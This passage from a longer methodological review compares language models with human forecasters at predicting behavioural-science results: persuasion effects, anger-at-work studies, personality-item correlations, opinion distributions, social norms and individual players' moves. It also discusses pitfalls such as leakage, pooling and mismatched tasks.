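Part of the excess can come from how researchers measure effects. Psychologists often use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a message shifts real people's average answer by 4 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, so d is 0.2. If simulated participants shift by the same amount but their standard deviation is only 10, d doubles to 0.4. Simulated answers often vary too little, so d can be too large even when the model predicts the average change correctly.

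That can't be the whole explanation for the *Nature* result if its effects are measured in points on the answer scale, which don't depend on the spread. In that case, the simulated participants' averages must also have moved too far. One plausible reason is that a simulated participant always takes in the message, which makes up a large part of the prompt, while a real participant may skim it, distrust it or have heard it before.

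### Studies the model could not have read

To check whether GPT-4 did well because its training data included the results, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or publicly posted when that data ended. If GPT-4 had mainly been recalling results, its correlation should have been much lower for these studies. The correlation remained high. In the working paper, it was 0.90 for these studies and 0.85 overall.

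This is good evidence against simple leakage. The model's training data may still include earlier experiments on the same topics, but an expert forecaster would use that knowledge too. The test also has an advantage over rewording old experiments, because a reworded study can still be recognisable.

We shouldn't conclude from 0.90 and 0.85 that GPT-4 was better at forecasting unpublished studies. A correlation depends on how much the real effects vary as well as on the forecaster's skill. If each prediction equals the real effect plus an unrelated error, and the effects and errors have standard deviations σ and e, the correlation is

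r = σ / √(σ² + e²).

A forecaster with errors of 5 points achieves a correlation of 0.89 when the effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 5, despite being equally accurate in both cases. This may help explain why correlations were lower in the megastudies, since treatments aimed at one outcome probably differ less in their effects than treatments from 70 unrelated experiments. Random error in the measured effects lowers correlations further, but the noise correction described earlier can adjust for it.

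Pooling effects from many studies into one correlation creates a related problem. A forecaster can score well by knowing which topics people are easily persuaded on, without knowing which of several messages on the same topic works best. Campaigns and policymakers usually want to know the latter, so scores within each study are more useful to them.

Commercial models also change or disappear, which makes it hard to repeat a test done with GPT-4. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that several prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, also produced high correlations.

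### One researcher or 119

In the *Nature* study, people and GPT-4 made their predictions in different ways. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave both nearly the same task, which was to predict the effects directly.

The experiment concerned anger at work. Teams of researchers had created 27 versions of it, using videos, audio recordings, written stories and other formats, and 7,665 people from 23 countries took part in total. In each version, a man or woman responded to an incident either with anger or without it, and participants rated that person on six characteristics: competence, warmth, being out of control, dominance, assertiveness and status. Counting each combination of target gender and participant gender separately gives 24 effects of anger to forecast. The results were not yet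 public when GPT-4 made its forecasts, so they could not have been in its training data.

A total of 119 researchers forecast the effects, and Lippert and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast all 24 effects 50 times. Effects are measured in Cohen's d, so a squared error of 0.09 means the forecast was off by 0.3 standard deviations.

| Forecast | Correlation with the results | Average squared error |
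|---|---|---|
| One researcher (mean) | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| One GPT-4 answer (mean) | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 119 researchers, averaged | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 50 GPT-4 answers, averaged | 0.89 | 0.03 |

A paper could truthfully report from this table that GPT-4 beat the experts, tied with them or lost to them, depending on which forecasts it compared. A single GPT-4 answer was better than the average researcher's forecast, but clearly worse than the average of 119 researchers' forecasts, with more than five times the squared error. The average of 50 GPT-4 answers did about as well as the researchers' average, with a slightly higher correlation and a slightly larger error.

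Even the one-to-one comparison depends on whether it uses the median or the mean. The median researcher and the median GPT-4 answer had the same squared error, 0.09. GPT-4 did better on the mean because it avoided very large errors. Its worst answer had an error of 0.39, compared with 3.33 for the worst researcher's forecast. A person who needs a single forecast and can't tell a good expert from a bad one has reason to value that consistency.

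Gender made less difference than expected, so the 24 effects were close to six effects repeated four times. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 24, and the high correlations mostly reflect differences between the six characteristics. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide (0.71 to 0.94 for the pooled researchers and 0.76 to 0.95 for pooled GPT-4), so the difference between 0.87 and 0.89 is not evidence that either predicted better.

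The researchers also shared a mistake that averaging their forecasts could not remove. They expected participants to penalise angry women more than angry men, and to see women as less competent, assertive and dominant, but these biases did not reliably appear.

Models improved very quickly on this task. The average of the forecasts from GPT-3.5, the previous generation, had a correlation of just 0.07 with the results.

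### Weak forecasters, strong pools

Lippert and colleagues then had 223 people from a university's pool of volunteers make the same forecasts. Before the volunteers got any help, their individual forecasts were poor, with an average correlation with the results of 0.43 in one group and 0.34 in the other. Averaging the forecasts within each group raised the correlations to 0.92 and 0.84, about the same as for the experts and GPT-4.

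We can work out roughly how this happens. If every forecaster has a correlation of r with the truth and their errors are unrelated, the average of N forecasts on the same scale has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/N).

If each forecaster's predictions correlate with the results at r = 0.43 and their errors are independent, the average of ten forecasters' predictions correlates at 0.83 and the average of a hundred at 0.98. The first group of volunteers, with more than a hundred people, reached only 0.92, so they probably shared some of their errors. A crowd can reach a correlation of 0.9 even if most of its members know little.

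The volunteers' pooled forecasts of effect sizes were much less accurate than the researchers', with squared errors of 0.13 and 0.17 against 0.02. This difference was most of the benefit of expertise here, and a test that used only correlation would have missed it.

The volunteers could then revise their forecasts. One group could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4, and its median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. The other group could search the internet but not use a chatbot, and its error fell from 0.30 to 0.28, a change that could be due to chance. The difference between the two improvements was not statistically significant either. A typical GPT-4 answer had an error of 0.09, so most volunteers would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's forecast instead of adjusting their own.

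### Predicting which answers go together

Pooling made an even bigger difference in a contest about personality questionnaires. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters to predict the correlation, from −1 to 1, between people's answers to two statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". A correlation between survey answers is not a treatment effect, but predicting it is a similar task, because a researcher would otherwise have to collect data to find either one.

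The test had 249 pairs, with about equal numbers of clearly negative, weak and clearly positive correlations. The 254 laypeople first had to pass a short lesson on correlations, which the 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science could skip. Each person saw 30 pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each answered all 249 pairs three times, with a long prompt that asked them to reason step by step, consider objections and take a deep breath. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested PersonalityMap, a smaller neural network trained on nearly a million pairs of personality items, none of which included items from the test.

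| Forecaster | Average error of one forecaster | Correlation of the median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap (one forecast per pair) | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The language models were more accurate than most individuals. GPT-4o had a smaller average error than about 96% of the laypeople and 70% of the academics, and Claude 3 Opus had a smaller average error than all of the laypeople and 95% of the academics. But both models' forecasts correlated less with the results than even the laypeople's median forecasts did, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals.

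These comparisons used different opponents and different scores. Without pooling, people's forecasts had correlations of only 0.68 (laypeople) and 0.70 (academics), so pooling accounts for much of the reversal. The pooled academics had significantly lower error than GPT-4o but not than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus had significantly lower error than the pooled laypeople, but GPT-4o did not. When Schoenegger and colleagues scored only whether a forecast correctly put the correlation below −0.1, above 0.1 or in between, they found no significant difference among the five.

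The models could gain little from pooling because each gave three answers at a temperature of 0, which makes the answers nearly identical. Each human median combined answers from at least 16 people with different ideas. Lippert and colleagues used a higher temperature and 50 answers, and pooling reduced GPT-4's squared error from 0.11 to 0.03. A comparison between a human crowd and a model should therefore pool varied answers from the model too, if people would use it that way.

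### Size and order can come apart in either direction

On the personality items, the language models were good at size and weaker at order, the reverse of GPT-4's pattern in the *Nature* study. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models know how large such correlations usually are, while people may be better at judging which are larger and which are smaller. They illustrate this with three pairs:

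| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average error | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | – | – |
| Person | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Model | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The person's forecasts are greatly exaggerated but in the right order, while the model's are close to the true values but wrongly rank the second pair above the first.

The forecasting method may explain why the weakness differs between studies. When a model states a number directly, it can draw on what it has read about typical results and stay within a sensible range. When researchers calculate an effect from simulated participants, nothing in the procedure keeps that effect at a realistic size. GPT-4's direct forecasts of the anger effects are consistent with this explanation, because their average had a squared error nearly as low as the experts'. But the studies also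 differ in their models, topics and human forecasters, so the explanation should be tested directly by having the same model forecast the same experiments both ways.

Leakage is harder to rule out for personality items than for the anger study, because psychologists have published extensively on how traits relate. A later study used questions that nobody had answered before. As 冯 (2026) reported in *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应*, Rotem Monsa and colleagues in Jerusalem had GPT-4 write one personality questionnaire from a psychiatric manual and another from an astrology textbook. Before 600 people filled them in, GPT-4 predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions with high accuracy. The report mentions no human forecasters, so the study provides evidence about leakage but not about whether people could have predicted the results as well.

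### Newer contests

Some more recent forecasting tests concern decisions made outside surveys, and people have done badly in them. Companies run A/B tests, in which they show each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and compare what the visitors do. Even the people who design these experiments find the results hard to forecast. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), only 10–20% of such experiments at Google and Bing improve the measure they were meant to improve.

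The study had experts predict the outcomes of 50 tests, and they were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Pooling their predictions did not help, as the majority of 15 experts was right on 24 of the 50 tests. The predictions they felt most confident about were right 49.3% of the time. The experts had similar ideas about which page should win each test, but those ideas were unrelated to which page won. Language models had the same ideas, so they often agreed with the experts and made the same mistakes.

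A version of the model that could decline to answer did better on the half of the tests it answered. It scored 0.31 on kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts scored −0.03, so a model had to do only slightly better than chance to beat them. The model's confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 0.555, so its advantage over chance may be tiny. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because counting only people's confident answers would not have raised their score.

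In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), recent models and two groups of people forecast how much backing Kickstarter campaigns would attract while the campaigns were still raising money. The results did not exist yet, which protects against leakage even better than using an unpublished study does. The best model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. The contest involved no experimental treatment, so a model could do well by recognising appealing products without being able to predict what would change a backer's mind.

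*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports a larger test, in which models read the plans that researchers had filed before their studies and forecast 3,068 treatment effects from 39 papers. All the results came out after the models' training cutoffs. The forecasts had small errors across many kinds of treatment, and the findings suggest that fuller descriptions of a study may improve them. To compare AI with people, the paper cites other forecasting tasks, such as predicting geopolitical events, on which AI has done better. This doesn't establish that AI would also beat economists at forecasting economic experiments. When most effects are small, a forecaster who always predicts no effect will also have small errors, so comparing the models with that baseline is as important as comparing them with people.

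Language models have done less well at simulating participants in field experiments, which measure what people do in their ordinary lives. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used two trials that had raised COVID vaccination rates, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. After training on part of a trial, models reproduced the vaccination rate in each of its groups but not how the treatments changed behaviour. For example, if 40% of the control group and 44% of the treated group get vaccinated, a model that predicts 42% for both is only 2 points off for each group but misses the entire effect. The simulated data also made the estimates no more precise than an ordinary regression with four survey items did.

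Both trials measured vaccinations, while most of the evidence for simulation comes from online experiments in which people read messages and answer questions about their attitudes. A model that accurately forecasts what people will say after reading a message may therefore be less accurate at forecasting what they will do weeks later.

### Simulated groups

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulated groups respond to experimental treatments as real groups do. They used three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. The second tested whether people are more likely to see hostile intent in a military incident when it causes deaths, and the third whether they like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

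In the original experiments, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups discussed the question as equals, and 365 groups advised a leader who made the decision. Zhu and colleagues recreated each group with one GPT-4o agent per member, gave each agent a persona, and let the agents talk in a shared chat. They took the leader's answer as the group's decision, or the median answer if the group had no leader.

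The simulated and real effects pointed in the same direction in five of the six group comparisons. Guessing by coin flip would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. Under a stricter test that considers statistical significance as well as direction, four of the six matched. On two of the three tasks, the simulated members agreed with one another more than real members did.

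The human participants in this study made no predictions, so the five matches out of six don't show whether GPT-4o forecasts group decisions better or worse than a diplomat or a student would. Leakage is also possible, since GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and the choice between lives lost and lives saved is a classic problem in psychology.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the simulation with running the experiment on fewer people, which is another way to anticipate its result. For the experiments on individuals, they estimated the effects from a quarter of the human data and measured how far these estimates were from the full result. The average error was about 0.086. Adding GPT-4o's predictions, with a weight estimated from the data, reduced it to 0.085. They then drew human samples in which some groups were overrepresented, to test whether the simulation could correct the imbalance.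 Across 120,000 draws, it reduced the error 40.7% of the time, and on average it made the estimates less accurate.

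## Predicting how a group will answer, and generating the answers

A pollster who wants to know how Democrats would answer a question can ask a language model to predict the percentage who would choose each answer, or can create a simulated sample by having the model answer as a Democrat many times and counting the results. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, so a poor simulated sample doesn't prove that the model is a poor predictor.

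Counting a model's answers makes sense only if the model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training text. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* states this assumption explicitly. Under it, sampling answers from the model would be much like sampling people from a crowd.

The biased-coin test described earlier is a reason for doubt, because the token probabilities Meister and colleagues measured were far from the proportion stated in the prompt. Rescaling the probabilities with a higher temperature made them more accurate, so much of the error came from probabilities that were too concentrated.

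When GPT-4 wrote out 30 coin flips in a row, the overall proportions were about right, but the probability of heads changed from one flip to the next. A run of answers therefore seems to be partly a description of the distribution, written one answer at a time, which may be why it fits better than the token probabilities do.

### The gap between stating and sampling

Meister and colleagues then compared the three methods on real opinions. They used 100 contested questions from American surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new set of ratings in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books, out of 235 in total. Each prompt named a group, such as Democrats or women. A second version also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. These are the average total variation distances over both versions and all three datasets:

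| Model | States the shares | Writes 30 answers | Token probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

The last column is what Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

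gap = (distance when writing 30 answers / distance when stating the shares) − 1.

Of the five models, Claude 3 Opus was the best at stating the shares but the second worst at writing out answers. A paper that tested only simulated samples would have ranked it below GPT-3.5, the weakest predictor in the table.

Token probabilities did worst. All three models did worse than a guess that gives every answer the same share, which requires no knowledge of the group and has a distance of 0.363. Rescaling the probabilities reduced GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3. Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that best fitted the true answers, so 0.273 is a best case that a researcher without those answers couldn't count on.

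Some of the gap may come from having only 30 answers. Thirty random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. If this chance error is independent of the model's own error, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. GPT-4's distance would then rise from 0.229 to √(0.229² + 0.115²), or 0.256, even if it sampled perfectly from the shares it states. That rise is about half of the gap between 0.229 and 0.278. By the same rough calculation, chance could explain nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap but less than a third of Claude 3 Opus's.

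However, a model that writes its answers in a row doesn't have to have this error. It can keep count and write 21 As and 9 Bs for a 70/30 split, which is closer to the truth than most random samples. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain more than the adjustment allows for, and a real difference remains for most of the models.

A researcher who needs individual answers can avoid the gap by asking the model what share of the group would give each answer, then using a random-number program to draw answers in those proportions. Meister and colleagues suggest this for models with a large gap. The method works for one question at a time, but it loses the connections between questions. Suppose the same 60% of a group supports two policies. Drawing the answers to each question separately would show only about 36% supporting both. To keep these connections, the researcher would have to ask the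 model how the answers are related or have it simulate whole respondents.

### People estimating the same shares

Meister and colleagues also asked online workers, paid $12 an hour, to estimate the shares for the American survey questions and the books. The workers saw the same group names and example answers as the models. For each question, four workers first gave their own answer, then estimated how the group had divided.

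Across the two datasets, people's distance was 0.250. GPT-4's was 0.204 when it stated the shares and 0.237 when it wrote out 30 answers. Three other models also beat people when stating the shares, while GPT-3.5, at 0.259, did slightly worse.

The averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of question. Meister and colleagues also report results separately for people who belonged to the group and people who didn't:

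| Task | People in the group | People outside it | GPT-4, stating shares | Equal shares for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions, group named | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.181 | 0.381 |
| Survey questions, with five examples | 0.283 | 0.278 | 0.179 | 0.381 |
| Books, group named | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.248 | 0.223 |
| Books, with five examples | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.208 | 0.223 |

GPT-4's lead was large on the survey questions and small on the books. When the prompt only named the group, both GPT-4 and people did worse on the books than a baseline that gives each of the four ratings a 25% chance. With five examples, GPT-4 did slightly better than this baseline. At least two things could explain why its lead was larger on the survey questions. Party affiliation is a better guide to political opinions than to taste in books. The models could also have read reports of the national surveys,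 whereas the book ratings were new, so some of GPT-4's lead on the survey questions could come from leakage.

Stereotyping explains part of the error in the book predictions. Given only that the readers were Democrats, models predicted on average that 13% would be very unlikely to read a given book and 25% would be very likely to. The actual shares were 33% and 12%. People made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Giving the models example answers greatly reduced their error.

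The separate errors for people inside and outside each group average about 0.28, higher than the overall 0.250. This suggests that Meister and colleagues averaged the four people's estimates before scoring them, since averaging their errors would have given about 0.28. If so, GPT-4 beat a pooled prediction from four people, and its lead over a single person is larger than the comparison with 0.250 implies.

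Meister and colleagues don't find the result encouraging. They argue that a model that does a little better than guesses from a few online workers is not a good substitute for a survey, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents and nobody would replace a survey with those workers' guesses.

On these two datasets, the discretization error implies that a poll of 30 real group members would be off by about 0.126. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a poll of roughly 11 people would match GPT-4's error of 0.204, and a poll of roughly 8 would match the human predictors. A pollster who can afford to survey more than about a dozen group members would therefore get a more accurate estimate from them than from GPT-4.

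But this is an argument against using the model to replace a survey, and the comparison with people is still the right test of predictive skill. Both had the same task and the same information, so the comparison shows how well the model uses that information. If people are poor at the task, beating them takes little skill, but without the human figure, a distance of 0.204 would have looked like a defect peculiar to language models. People in this study also weren't significantly worse at predicting other groups than their own, so hostility between the parties can't be the main reason for their errors.

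### Stated and sampled distributions in newer models

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to moral questions. It used 144 short scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from extremely immoral to extremely moral, and 38 questions on family values from surveys in 32 countries. One method was to ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat its answers as a sample of people. Others were to ask it for the share of people giving each answer, or for the mean and standard deviation of people's answers. Asking directly for shares and standard deviations captured the range of human opinion better than the usual methods did.

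Repeatedly asking a model to answer as itself fails to show how a group will answer. Asking one person the same question a thousand times would similarly show how much she wavers, but reveal little about how much she disagrees with her neighbours.

Asking for a mean and standard deviation also has a weakness, because the researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution. Dillion and colleagues used a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. If half the population rates an act +3 and the other half −3, the mean is 0, and the bell curve puts more people at this neutral midpoint than at either +3 or −3. Another of their methods therefore also asked the model whether opinion had two peaks.

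The models were fairly good at predicting how much people would disagree about a question but poor at judging how far off their own estimates were. A researcher could use such a model to find contested questions, but shouldn't rely on it to identify its own mistakes.

The survey data from the 32 countries came out after the training cutoffs of the two models tested on them, so the models can't have been trained on those results. Dillion and colleagues didn't have people estimate the distributions, so their study shows which way of asking the models works better, but not whether people would have been more accurate.

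*BehaviorBench* compares stated and simulated distributions in newer models, on nine tasks involving economic games and a personality questionnaire. It uses the Wasserstein distance, so lower numbers are better. The games are scored on a scale from 0 to 100, and the questionnaire has five possible answers. Here are results for three recent general models and Centaur, a model that its developers trained further on data from psychology experiments:

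| Model | First moves in games, simulated | First moves in games, stated | Questionnaire answers, simulated | Questionnaire answers, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The gap between predicting a group's answers and generating them has not disappeared as models have improved. On the games, the three general models were three to four times as far from the human distribution when they simulated players as when they estimated what share of players would make each move. One reason appears to be that they make the same move every time they simulate a player. In the dictator game, 11 of the 20 models tested had exactly the same error, which is what would happen if they all gave away the same amount every time.

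The comparison on the questionnaire is less direct because the model received more information in the simulation. It was given each respondent's demographics, while the stated distribution came from a single question about the whole population. The general models in the table still did better with the single question. But on the task of predicting people's ages from their personality scores, Claude Opus 5's simulated distribution was closer to the real one than its stated distribution was (3.7 against 5.9).

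Centaur reverses the pattern, with the second-best average rank on simulated distributions and the worst of 17 models on stated ones. Its training taught it to choose as participants in experiments do, which doesn't require estimating what percentage of a population will make each choice. The extra training may even have damaged the original model's ability to make such estimates. Other models trained on behavioural data also tended to do better when simulating, so researchers can't assume that asking for percentages is always best.

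Across all 17 models, the rankings on prediction and simulation had a correlation of 0.51. Models that were good at one were usually good at the other, but there were enough exceptions that a test of simulation can't replace a test of prediction. BehaviorBench has no human predictors, so it doesn't show which models would beat people at either.

### Do role-playing agents act as they predict?

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can check a simulation in advance by asking the model what its simulated people will do. They used the trust game, in which the first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to give back.

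Mannekote and colleagues used three models from 2024, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model predicted how a trait such as age, education or openness would affect the amount people send, either by ranking the levels of the trait from most to least trusting or by estimating how many dollars people at each level would send. The model then played the first player as 50 different personas, and the researchers compared the predicted ranking with the ranking in the simulated results.

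The median correlation between the two rankings across nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. These figures are rough because some traits have very few levels. Citizenship, for example, has two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a random ranking would score 1 half the time.

The models also predicted the size of the traits' effects inaccurately. When they predicted dollar amounts, the share of the variation they attributed to openness differed from its share in the simulation by about 55 percentage points. Mannekote and colleagues found that such dollar predictions generally overstated the effects of traits, so a researcher who relied on them would expect personas to differ far more than they did.

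Putting a model's own predictions in the role-playing prompt had mixed results. The correlation between predicted and simulated rankings rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. When Mannekote and colleagues altered the predictions slightly before adding them, all three models followed the altered version poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30. Researchers who know that a simulation has a pattern wrong may therefore struggle to correct it by describing the right one.

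In a second test, each model predicted its own moves over up to six rounds against a partner who returned a fixed amount. For most combinations of model and partner, the predictions were worse for rounds further ahead.

People also fail to act as they predict they will, like the students who expected to buy a daffodil and didn't. A mismatch between prediction and action can therefore be humanlike, but in a simulation it means that one of the two must be wrong about people. Mannekote and colleagues compared the models only with themselves, so their results don't show whether the predictions or the actions were closer to what real players do. The researchers suggest that models that reason at length before answering may be more consistent, but they didn't test any.

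### Predicting the norm or stating one's own view

A comparison can also misjudge how well people predict if it treats their own answers as predictions of the group's answers. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4.5 was more accurate than every one of 555 people. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), so each scenario received about 40 ratings. They then measured how far each participant's and each model's ratings were from the average ratings.

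| Model | Mean error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The participants, however, were asked only for their own ratings, whereas the models were asked to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give. Strimling and colleagues describe the prompt as presenting the task that participants had, but acknowledge in a note on method that the tasks were not identical.

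The score counts a participant's disagreement with the average as a prediction error. As an extreme case, suppose half of the participants rate a behaviour 3, the other half rate it 7, and all of them know that the average is 5. Each participant has an error of 2. A model that predicts 6 has an error of 1 and beats them all, although every participant would have predicted the average perfectly if asked.

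Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness reflects more than personal preference. Someone who says it is inappropriate to shout in church is reporting a norm she believes others share, so her rating is an estimate of the group's standard. This argument is plausible, and more so for norms than for something like interest in a book. But people can know they are stricter than most, and they have no reason to correct for that when asked for their own rating. Strimling and colleagues accept that a study giving people and models the same task would be a useful next step.

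GPT-4.5's estimates were about as accurate as a poll asking six Americans for their own ratings, which is useful but less striking than beating all 555 people. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, with a typical standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, one person's rating typically misses the average by about 1.6 points, and the average of six people's ratings misses it by about 1.6/√6, or 0.65, which is close to GPT-4.5's error.

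A later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, collected the missing predictions. It asked 320 people and six language models to estimate the population's average ratings for the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the original conclusion about individuals held up, although the original comparison couldn't establish it.

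Many of the 320 people gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average. This gives some support to the argument that people treat the two questions alike. It also means part of the models' lead may come from people's difficulty with the format, as in the token-guessing contest. Someone who thinks nearly everyone disapproves of a behaviour may answer 0 without considering that a few lenient ratings would raise the average to 1 or 2.

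Averaging again greatly improved the estimates of people, whose errors varied from person to person, but it helped little with the models, which tended to make the same errors. Combining people's and models' estimates worked substantially better than using either alone.

Strimling and colleagues' data show roughly how little there is to gain from averaging models. The correlations between the errors of their four models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. If N predictors have errors of the same size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

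√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N).

For four models with ρ = 0.49, this is 0.79, so averaging removes about a fifth of the error. If the errors were independent, it would remove half. Even an unlimited number of such models could remove only 30%. Part of the correlation comes from chance errors in the human averages, which affect every model's score in the same way, but the models also shared some real misjudgments. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people gave it 6.4, and two of the other three models also rated it at least 1.5 points too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models were also too lenient about kissing at the movies.

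These scenarios were all about the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers 90 societies. Within a society, GPT-5.4's estimates followed the survey averages closely, with a correlation above 0.8 across scenarios. Its estimates of how norms differ between societies had a correlation of only 0.24 with the real differences. A model can therefore correctly predict that shouting is less acceptable than talking almost everywhere, but poorly predict where people object to shouting most. Few people could predict that for 90 societies either, so the low correlation alone doesn't show that the model predicts worse than people do. But a high score on one country's norms is weak evidence of how well a model can predict differences between populations.

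## Predicting what one person will do

A model's errors about different people can cancel out when it estimates how a group will answer, but not when it predicts what one person will do. Accuracy then depends heavily on what the predictor knows about that person, so researchers comparing people with models need to keep track of what information each had.

### Guessing a player's next moves

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models predict a person's actions in a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. Ten people each acted out ten routines, such as patrolling the edge of the grid clockwise or carrying blocks of one colour to a corner. Each routine lasted 30 steps, and at each step the person could move in one of four directions, stay put, or pick up or drop a block. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a routine and predicted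 the next five.

Several algorithms predicted the same players. One of them, ROTE, which Jha and colleagues developed, has a language model write up to 30 short computer programs that might have produced the moves so far. ROTE then predicts the next move by a vote of these programs, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier moves. To calculate the weights, it assumes that a player following a program takes the action the program specifies with probability 1 − ε and each of the other five actions with probability ε/5. If ε is 0.1, each move that one program gets right and another gets wrong multiplies the first program's weight relative to the second's by 0.9/0.02, or 45, so a few programs soon dominate the vote.

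This table gives the algorithms' accuracy over several future steps, both for the human players and for computer-controlled players that followed the routines exactly:

| Method | Computer players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 30% |
| Asking a language model for the next move | 34% | 18% |
| Inferring the player's goals and beliefs | 20% | 16% |
| Choosing one of the six actions at random | 17% | 17% |

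The two rival methods that used language models predicted human players' moves no better than chance. ROTE did clearly better, and one variant predicted about 33% of moves correctly. That would look like a poor result without human predictors to compare it with.

Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicted the human players about as accurately as people did, though they show people's accuracy only in charts. For the computer players, they also give statistical tests, which found no significant difference between ROTE and people in predicting either one step (p = 0.31) or several (p = 0.17). With only 25 human predictors, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference, so they don't establish that the two were equally accurate.

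Before each prediction task, people also watched three other games by the same player, while the algorithms saw only the current one. People predicted five steps ahead, to keep the session short, and the algorithms predicted ten. Jha and colleagues consider the comparison fair because language models were trained on a great deal of code for grid worlds. That knowledge can replace a tutorial on how such games work, but it doesn't show what this particular player tends to do. The researchers also chose ROTE's settings by testing them on a fifth of the data, and the human predictors had no such practice. Nobody has measured how much the extra games favour people or how much the tuning favours ROTE.

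Although ROTE and people tied on average, ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, such as going up and down between two walls. People did much better on clockwise patrols and on routines with a goal, such as moving blocks to a corner. ROTE's language model had only 16 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and Jha and colleagues think a stronger one might be needed to match people on the harder routines.

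The players were following instructions, so the study measures how well a predictor can recognise a routine. It reveals little about whether the predictor could work out what a player is like as a person.

### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to give a model that kind of knowledge. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Its script, which sociologists had written for another project, began with the person's life story and moved on to topics such as race and policing. The participants then answered surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. For each participant, GPT-4o read the full interview transcript and answered the questions as that person.

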